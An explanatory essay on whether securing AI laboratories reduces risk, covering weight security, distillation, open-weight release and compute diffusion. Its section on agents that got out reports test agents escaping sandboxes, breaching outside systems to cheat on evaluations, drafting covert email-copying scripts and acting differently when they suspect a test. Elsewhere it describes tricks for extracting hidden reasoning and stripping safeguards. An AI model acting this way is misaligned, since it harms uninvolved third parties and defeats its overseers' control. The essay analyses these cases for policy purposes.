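# Does securing AI laboratories reduce risk when others can acquire the technology?

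## What laboratory containment covers

Laboratory containment is the set of measures inside an AI laboratory that stop its models, research secrets and test agents from getting out. These include guarded servers, limits on what employees can copy, and barriers around the computers where staff try out new systems. Acquisition control, by contrast, is any rule on who may buy, rent, download, copy or build an AI system or its inputs. If acquisition control is weak, it is unclear how much risk even strong containment removes.

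On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic withheld it from commercial release and opened it only to a defensive program, Project Glasswing (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Defenders in the program found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to a team at Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. Z.ai also began by sharing its model with selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Within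 weeks it published the model for anyone to download.

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview scored close together on ExploitBench, a demanding test that uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Those figures come from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. GLM-5.3 did slightly less well in outside measurements. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would place it somewhat behind Mythos Preview, then about four months old. The security company Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 attack scenarios, Irregular's strongest result so far for a downloadable model,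 according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

A comparable system is one from another source that can do the dangerous task about as well as the contained one. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading laboratory and its availability from a less restricted source. For attacks on browsers, GLM-5.3 was roughly comparable to Mythos Preview after a lag of under five months. Z.ai developed GLM-5.3 itself, so the model would have been available even if Anthropic's security had been perfect.

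How much damage followed is in dispute. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. By October 30, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, he still largely held that view but admitted he was nervous about it.

### Weights, access and safeguards

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Anyone with the weights and enough compute (chips and computing time) can run the model. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running a copy, so a thief who takes the weights skips the most expensive step but still needs machines to run the model. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, observed that large or heavily used models are more likely than small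 ones to run in commercial data centers, and that this affects how well legal takedown requests can work against them.

Most customers never receive the model's weights. They use hosted access, sending requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, ban a customer, tighten a filter or withdraw the model.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives several benefits of doing so. A hospital or a bank can run such a model on its own machines without sending data to the provider. Users can adapt the model to their work, and the provider cannot later change or retire their copy. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. But AISI notes that a developer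 who publishes the weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, since copies can circulate on private machines that no one oversees.

Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests, or that let its operator block them. Anthropic's current products show that one model can be released with very different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two versions released together in November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. In the broadly available Fable, classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests) block high-risk cybersecurity work and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers instead. Organizations can apply for Mythos through verification programs, an example of vetted access, in which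 the company checks who customers are and what they want before letting them use the model. Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity program can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed.

Safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Classifiers and bans work only when the model runs on a server that the developer controls. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the weights when others obtain them, but AISI warns that people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. Fasano and colleagues report that in Anthropic's simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3,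 so the comparison with Claude needs some caution. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, supports the general finding: it found that the safeguards of Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, allowed help with developing attacks.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A customer with hosted access can collect millions of answers and train a new model on them without obtaining the original weights. Anthropic counts illicit distillation among the threats it defends against, according to Help Net Security, but securing the weights does not prevent it.

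### Weights, secrets and insiders

Weights are hard to protect because they have to sit, in usable form, on the machines that answer customers. Laboratories usually keep few copies, let few people and programs read them, and watch the machines that hold them. They can also cap the rate at which data leaves the building. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, makes a file of about a terabyte. Copying it through an outgoing line limited to ten megabytes a second would take a thief nearly 28 hours, during which someone may notice. The limit would not impede ordinary text answers.

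The standard reference on the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, an American research institute. The team identified 38 ways to attack a laboratory's weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They used this analysis to define five security levels, each designed to counter a stronger attacker than the last. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes it under the same title.

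| Security level | Attacker the level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who try their luck or put in only moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hacking organizations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same organizations when the theft is a top priority for them |

Even the highest security level does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn level five into concrete requirements, defines it as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions. The cautious wording is sensible because these institutions have expertise years ahead of anything public, and a laboratory cannot test its defenses against methods it has never seen.

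The security levels are a good scale, but the public has almost no information about which level the leading laboratories meet. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker gives a personal estimate after noting that nobody states the level publicly. The speaker also says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming rarer. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the top level, which would make little sense if American laboratories had already reached it.

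Once comparable systems exist, the attackers at each level also differ in how they can get one without theft. A criminal group that SL3 keeps out could not train a leading model itself, but it can download one. A state that only SL5 would keep out may be able to train its own. Strong security denies both of them the laboratory's model, and this protection is most valuable while that model is well ahead of whatever else they can get.

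A downloadable model that matches the Mythos Preview of April 2026 is no substitute for the much more capable models that the best-guarded laboratories held that December. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a cyber range (a simulated network that a model attacks from start to finish) that represented a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a test on a harder range, which has stronger security controls and no way in deliberately planted by its builders. Both OpenAI models in the title broke through in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

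AISI ran those tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. A laboratory needs versions without safeguards to measure what a model can do, but an employee who misuses one, or a thief who steals its weights, does not face the filters that a paying customer faces. Security staff can cut the number of people with access, log what they do and require a second person's approval for sensitive steps. Insiders are still harder to keep out than thieves, because some employees need access to work on the model.

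Research secrets, the techniques and design know-how that let a laboratory get more out of the same compute, are even harder to contain than model weights. Weights are a single digital object, while know-how is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and employees' memories, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the 2024 framework to these secrets. It lists 44 methods of attack in nine categories and defines five "insight security levels" to match five grades of adversary. It describes what protecting a given secret would probably take but does not advise laboratories to protect every one. A leaked technique may be as useful to a rival developer as a leaked model, because it helps the rival build its next model sooner.

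### Agents that got out

Besides guarding against thieves and disloyal employees, containment must prevent accidents during testing. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Before release, a laboratory tests how well its agents can attack computer systems. It runs these tests in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where an agent can freely attack dummy targets. If the sandbox leaks, the agent could attack real systems.

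That happened repeatedly in 2026. The most serious known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to the chronology in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test compromised Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on July 19. OpenAI said in its first disclosure that the agents were looking for secret information they could use to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems. When OpenAI's staff made contact, Hugging Face was already reconstructing events using its own open-source models.

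OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26, which found that its staff had not known of the attack while it was happening (Fortune, 2026). The agents had also got into other outsiders' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, two weeks before the attack. Responders traced the activity to the agents, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The monitoring had worked, but staff made the wrong decision about the alert. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published a 91-page analysis on August 26, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Public knowledge of the June alert therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own word, although a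 company has little reason to invent a warning it failed to act on.

Other disclosures came in quick succession. On July 30 Anthropic said that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. In *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, Molige (2026), a manager at a security vendor, treats those incidents as a lesson for ordinary companies about their own defenses. On August 5 both AISI and OpenAI reported further escapes. In *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, Constantin (2026) describes one agent that set out to plant malicious software and another that broke into a real website. In *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, Cross (2026) reports that Meta had a case as well and that agents in AISI's study took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Cross writes for a small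 news site, and outlets differ in their tallies of the incidents, so the numbers are best taken as approximate.

The tests affected people who had no part in them. Carlson (2026), writing for lawyers in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, reports that over the year, agents in training or evaluation accessed Australia's Medicare statistics service and nonpublic data at a research organization, and altered a third party's database.

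A tighter sandbox would have prevented the agents from reaching Hugging Face, and a decision on June 27 to halt the run might have too. Background checks on every buyer would not have helped, because the harm did not involve a customer, a download or a foreign rival. In this case containment removes risk on its own, whatever competitors sell or publish.

OpenAI traced the behavior behind the breach back to May and called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's coverage of the August report. Alignment is the fit between what a system pursues and what its makers want from it. Containment has gaps, and an agent that looks for a way out constantly tests it. In a smaller, later episode, OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that an agent had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI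 suspects, but is not sure, that the cause was training meant to make its models resist hidden instructions from outsiders, as Hindustan Times reported. The remedies in OpenAI's own account of the July breach therefore include work on alignment and slower capability growth when safeguards lag behind, as well as better security.

There are signs that models can become less prone to break out. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, using more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 and the related Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic concedes makes their behavior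 in real settings harder to predict. Some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they suspect a test.

A laboratory's containment also covers only that laboratory. Agents also misbehaved in tests at AISI, a government testing body with no product to sell. Anyone who downloads a capable model and has it work autonomously on a task faces the same problem, usually with fewer staff and less monitoring. In Irregular's evaluations, GLM-5.3 violated its instructions, and the main finding was that it cheated to get correct answers, as OpenAI's agents had tried to do in July.

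### Five dangers

Containment is meant to prevent theft and laboratory accidents. It does not address the other dangers. A customer who misuses a hosted model already has an account from the company, so the protection against that misuse comes from safeguards and vetting. A person who misuses a published model needs no account. A developer elsewhere who trains a comparable system from scratch uses nothing from the laboratory, except any leaked research. The table assumes that a laboratory carries out containment well, and its middle column covers containment alone, without safeguards or acquisition control.

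| Danger | Does containment address it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or research secrets | Yes, up to the strength of attacker it can withstand | Locks and monitoring act directly on the thief or the insider; know-how leaks more easily than weights |
| Accident in the laboratory, such as a test agent reaching outside systems | Yes, at that laboratory only | A sound sandbox and a prompt halt protect outsiders, whoever the customers are |
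| Misuse by a customer | No | The customer has permission to use the model; safeguards and vetted access have to do the work |
| Misuse of a published model | No | Anyone can hold the weights, and the developer cannot recall them |
| Independent development elsewhere | Hardly | Guarded secrets may slow a rival down, but cannot stop one with its own researchers and compute |

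## How outsiders obtain a comparable system without breaching the laboratory

An outsider can get capabilities similar to a guarded model's without breaking into the laboratory. They can buy access to the model, directly or through someone else, or train a copy on its answers. They can also download a model that another developer has published, train one from scratch, or buy a company or hire staff that can build one. These routes differ in how much money and skill they require, and in whether anyone can later cut off the outsider's use of the system.

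### Hosted access, direct and resold

The cheapest route is to become a customer. An outsider needs an account, a means of payment and an address in a country the developer serves, and pays by use instead of buying machines. The customer gets answers from the guarded model itself, at full capability except where safeguards intervene. The developer can refuse the customer, block a request or close the account. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

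Attackers can do serious harm with ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator who used Claude to rebuild malware whenever a security product detected it. The company links this operator to Russian state espionage. In another case, criminals stole a victim company's API keys (the passwords programs use to send requests to a model) and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The theft gave them access to the hosted model without having to breach the laboratory. Anthropic says it disrupted both operations, but only after the attackers had used the model against real targets.

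Someone whom a model's developer would refuse can get access through an intermediary. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, traces this supply chain. Cloud companies such as Amazon resell models on their own servers. Amazon promises customers not to share their requests or the model's answers with the developer, so the developer may see little of how the model is used there. Routing services such as OpenRouter pass on requests under their own credentials, which hides the end user, and spread them across many models, so no single developer sees all the traffic.

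Other resellers, which Chinese users call transfer stations, exist to evade the rules. They buy or steal credentials, send requests through servers concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, and sell access on shopping sites such as Taobao. The largest Claude reseller that CNAS found had completed more than 50,000 transactions. One relay company, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses. A developer can still read prompts sent through a transfer station, because its model has to answer them, but often cannot tell who sent them or link them to other requests.

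Resale makes vetting by account unreliable. Anthropic investigated an account that had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, and found a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. A company can also buy access through an affiliate in a permitted country, and restricted Chinese firms have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). A reseller's customer gets no more than a direct customer does, and loses access when the developer finds the account, until the reseller supplies another.

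### How answers become training data

A customer can also use the answers for distillation, a word that has a strict technical meaning as well as the loose one used so far. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the technical sense, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out in 2015, a student model learns to match all of a teacher model's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them q₁, q₂ and q₃. The student's training penalty is −(0.6 log q₁ + 0.3 log q₂ + 0.1 log q₃), which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

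A customer usually sees only the token that the teacher picked. If that was the first of the three, the penalty reduces to −log q₁, and the student learns nothing about the other two from that answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that hosted models do not expose the information that technical distillation needs. In practice, developers produce synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written.

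A developer first collects prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as programming. It sends them to the stronger model, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. Then it trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The training set can be small. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to help translate and process them, and trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the resulting 10,750 examples, according to Mediafax's Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* (2026).

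The most valuable text is often the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because it shows the student model how to reach a solution. Many US developers therefore hide it. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on, so customers try to trick models into revealing it. Anthropic reports that one laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Another told Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages.

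A stronger model can also help without supplying the text that the student imitates. CNAS describes developers who use it to remove errors and duplicates from their training data, and others who use it as a grader. Grading matters in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts hard problems and a checker rewards the attempts that succeed. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether a model has translated a large codebase into another programming language without breaking anything takes a capable grader, such as Claude or GPT.

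An outsider may be able to obtain a model's answers without questioning it directly. According to Anthropic, resellers often save their customers' conversations without asking, and laboratories buy the transcripts. The company also alleges that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI answered some of its users with Claude instead of its own model, Kimi, and kept the exchanges for training.

### What the copy gains and lacks

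Distillation helps most when a developer is starting from little. Lambert gives the example of a physics benchmark on which US laboratories are far ahead. A developer could collect prompts, buy answers from a leading model and use them to get started. Distillation also saves the developer computing power, since the American company's chips generate the data. Interconnects observes that buying answers is one of the few ways a developer without enough chips can obtain more compute, and it is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

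Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distilling a leading model's general reasoning helped a student model toward dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, even when the exchanges contained little on either subject. Anthropic gives few details of the experiments and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. If Anthropic is right, a filter that blocks dangerous questions would not stop a distiller from obtaining much of the model's dangerous capability. The student also does not inherit the original model's classifiers or account bans, and its developer decides whether to train it to refuse anything.

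But a distilled model is not a duplicate, because the developer doesn't get the original's weights and has to supply a reasonably strong model of its own as the student. Answers from a good teacher sometimes make a student worse, and Lambert notes that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model rather than the most capable one. Purchased answers also can't replace reinforcement learning, which corrects the tendencies of the model in training and so needs that model's own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing time.

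When Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, announced his memorandum of April 23, 2026, he said that foreign actors who extract American models cannot replicate their full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Whether a distilled model is comparable to the original therefore depends on the task. It may match the original at routine programming but remain well behind on problems unlike those its developer collected.

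### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it described a much larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, and said it had disrupted campaigns by seven China-based laboratories since February. The table gives Anthropic's counts, and the last column estimates total tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Interconnects assumed that range for the February campaigns, and applying it to Alibaba is a guess.

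| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents, coding, use of tools | 130 to 325 billion |
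| Alibaba (May to July) | Over 151 million | Written-out reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 1.5 to 4 trillion |

OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning examples from 2025, has about 10 billion tokens, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. By that measure, all the campaigns except DeepSeek's were large. A third of the February total would be roughly 8 to 20 times the fine-tuning data behind DeepSeek's R1 model, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS overstates the difference when it argues that even a third would exceed the R1 data by orders of magnitude. DeepSeek's actual share of the total was smaller than the R1 data.

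Alibaba's collection seems to have accelerated. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day. The September figure averages about 1.6 million a day from May to July, though some of the increase could come from better detection. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's operators quickly moved to another. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to Anthropic.

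Other American companies have made similar accusations. Google documented a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, but did not name the country or company behind it. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had found related activity among more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot.

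The US government has adopted the accusation. In the OSTP memorandum, Kratsios wrote of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, based mainly in China, that used tricks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts to expose proprietary information, Asia Times reported. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese AI companies' development strategy in a joint advisory, according to CyberScoop.

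The advisory also bears on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the downloadable model that came close to Mythos Preview at attacking browsers. The agencies allege that by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens of output from two American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). If they are right, Z.ai developed its models with some help from American ones, which it accessed as a customer. It probably did not learn from Mythos Preview, because only approved organizations could use that model and Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against it.

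### Replies, and how much distillation explains

The accused companies have said little. None of the three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February had answered publicly when TechInformed reported the claim. DeepSeek had said earlier that its V3 model learned from ordinary web pages and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. That statement does not rule out unintentional use of ChatGPT answers that other people had posted online. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, IBTimes UK reports. Alibaba had not replied to questions from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

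In that article, Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime's institute, defended distillation as a common technique across the industry and called Anthropic's complaint an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind it. The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations baseless, according to GMA News. When American officials raised the matter privately in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials answered that distillation is an ordinary technique but offered to act on proven theft, Mediafax reports.

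Tian is right that the technique is ordinary, since laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The American complaint is about false identities, stolen cards and using the models' answers to build a competitor, which the sellers' terms forbid. Neither point shows how much the answers helped.

Anthropic says the accused laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. CNAS argues that well-run firms in a fiercely competitive market were unlikely to put so much effort into something that did not work. It also quotes a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and notes that China has few firms selling the kind of expert-made training data that American laboratories buy.

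Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks distillation contributes less. Responding to the February accusation, he judged the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and doubted distillation was crucial even for the heavier users, though he thought the larger volumes could meaningfully improve a model. By August he considered the technique less and less important, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He added that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 probably came too early to have learned from Anthropic's Fable 5. Chinese industry sources likewise told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs had contributed to their progress.

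A developer could in principle measure how much distillation helps by training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. According to CNAS, nobody outside the companies can run this experiment, because outsiders lack access to the student model, its other training data and the distilled answers, and a full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Their makers may have distilled science and programming skills, or they may have put their limited compute into those skills because customers pay for them.

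The evidence supports a moderate estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. Lambert made his first assessment before anyone had reported the Alibaba campaign, which was roughly nine times as large as the three February campaigns together. A campaign that large makes it hard to call the benefit "negligible" for every company. The agencies' word "core" is stronger than the evidence they or the companies have made public. Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, predicts that ending distillation completely would set some Chinese laboratories back temporarily, especially the independent ones, while large technology companies would rely on their own data. That seems plausible, since Alibaba or ByteDance could afford to replace the purchased answers in other ways.

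Recent defenses may test the prediction. Anthropic says new safeguards cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent, and that it often bans their accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, according to IBTimes UK. Anonymous sources claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose defenses were looser, but no public technical evidence confirms this. Even if the claim is false, one company's defenses against distillation protect only its own models, and a distiller can use whichever capable model is least guarded.

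### Downloading published weights

Downloading an open-weight model requires no deception. The file is usually free, although a large model needs expensive machines to run well. Users without such machines can rent them or use a cloud service, and the big American cloud companies offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Downloading a model gives the user the full weights, and they can then retrain it, remove its refusals and run as many copies as their hardware allows. This can be stopped effectively only before the weights are published, so it is too late to recall powerful recent releases such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

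Published models are also a convenient source of training data. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its own model, Inkling, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital. This was lawful, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit the equivalent. According to CNAS, once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's abilities into its own and published the result, every other developer can distill from that model without opening any false accounts.

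### Chips and independent training

A developer that trains its own model needs chips, data, engineers and a lot of money. CNAS puts the cost of a leading training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites an Epoch AI projection that it will pass one billion by 2027. DeepSeek's R1 appeared to be far cheaper in January 2025, with a reported training cost of about $6 million. Just Security argues that engineering only partly explains the low figure, since DeepSeek had also drawn on American models and, according to US officials, obtained restricted chips for later work.

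A developer can rent computing power instead of buying chips. Chinese laboratories have used cloud companies in third countries and have physically carried training data to computing centers in Southeast Asia. The owner of a rented cluster can end the contract, but once training is finished, the customer can keep a copy of the weights elsewhere. A shortage of computing power can block this route. The United States controlled about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 14 percent, according to a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that Just Security cites. Rules on chips and rentals are meant to preserve that lead, though smuggling weakens them.

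Access to compute also affects who develops new ideas. Epoch AI observes in an essay that the companies with the most compute produced many of the most notable innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models. Laboratories with fewer chips mostly have to copy. Guarding research secrets slows copying, but a rival can still work out the same technique, particularly after seeing it work in a commercial product.

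### Buying a company or hiring its staff

Outsiders can also gain know-how by hiring a laboratory's researchers. A laboratory can stop a departing researcher from taking files, but the researcher will remember which approaches failed and roughly how the successful one worked. The cost to a rival is mainly pay. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices, according to Epoch AI. It suspects that this gap helps explain why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A richer employer could reverse the flow by paying more, but it would still need compute to turn what the new staff know into a model.

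Buying the whole company delivers far more: the weights, the code, the contracts for computing power and many of the people. The laboratory's security measures don't keep out its new owner. A government that reviews takeovers can block the sale, and the current owners can refuse it. Almost no one can afford the most valuable laboratories, but a small developer may have useful models or expertise and be easily affordable for a state or a large company.

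### What can be taken back

A seller that hosts a model can revoke a customer's access to it. Even the US military depends on such sellers. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that requires vendors to get government approval before they disable or alter AI systems that American forces depend on. The rule would be unnecessary if the armed forces held the weights of every model and could run them on their own.

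Once someone has a model's weights, in practice no one can take them back, because a court can order the files deleted but cannot find every copy. Distillation has a similar effect even though the company can revoke access to its model. A ban stops the distiller from collecting more answers, but the distiller keeps the answers already saved and the abilities a model has learned from them. Quick detection therefore matters much more against a distiller than against an ordinary customer who breaks the rules. If a company takes three months to notice a campaign, the distiller may already have all the data it needs.

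In the table, "perfectly secured" means that no thief, disloyal insider or escaping agent can get anything out of the laboratory, though it still sells hosted access to its models.

| Route | What the outsider needs | What the outsider ends up holding | Can anyone take it back? | Would perfect laboratory security block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying hosted access | An account and payment by use | Answers from the guarded model | Yes, the seller can end access | No |
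| Buying through an affiliate or reseller | A willing intermediary, sometimes false credentials | The same answers, with less scrutiny | Yes, once the seller identifies the account | No |
| Distillation | Many answers, a model to train, some compute | Weights of a partial copy | Access yes, the copy no | No |
| Downloading published weights | A free file and machines to run it | The full weights | No | No, unless the file came from a theft |
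| Training independently on bought or rented chips | Large amounts of compute, data, staff and money | Its own weights | Rented chips yes, the finished weights no | No, though well-kept secrets slow it |
| Hiring staff | Competitive pay and compute for them to use | Know-how | No | Only in part: files stay behind, memories do not |
| Buying a company | The purchase price, the owners' consent and any official approval | Weights, code, staff and contracts | Rarely, once the weights have been copied | No |

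## How quickly comparable systems become available

Training a model from scratch is the most expensive way to get a comparable system, but it becomes cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of why that happens and who benefits. Money buys computing operations, and cheaper chips mean more operations per dollar. Operations produce performance, and better training methods mean more performance per operation. Combining the two steps gives

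p = f(i)

where i is the money spent on training compute and p is the finished model's performance, such as its accuracy at predicting the next word. Both chips and methods improve, so the function f improves as well. If f₀ describes this year and f₁ next year, then f₁(i) > f₀(i) for every budget i.

A developer with a fixed budget can therefore get a better model next year than this year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Suppose a budget is just enough to reach a certain level of performance this year. Next year the same budget will exceed that level. Assuming more money always buys more performance, a smaller budget will then be enough to reach it. The access effect is that this level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford it.

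A made-up example shows both effects. Suppose that performance is log₁₀(A × i), where A is efficiency and starts at 1, and that a dangerous capability appears at a performance of 10.

| Training budget | A = 1 | A = 10 | A = 1,000 | A = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 9 | **10** | 12 | 14 |
| $10 million | 7 | 8 | **10** | 12 |
| $100,000 | 5 | 6 | 8 | **10** |

In a simple example, a billion-dollar laboratory is the first to reach a capability score of 10, followed by a mid-sized company and then a small group of enthusiasts. By the time the mid-sized company reaches 10, the laboratory has reached 12. It stays two points ahead because the improvements that let smaller developers reach the old score also raise the laboratory's. Leaders therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

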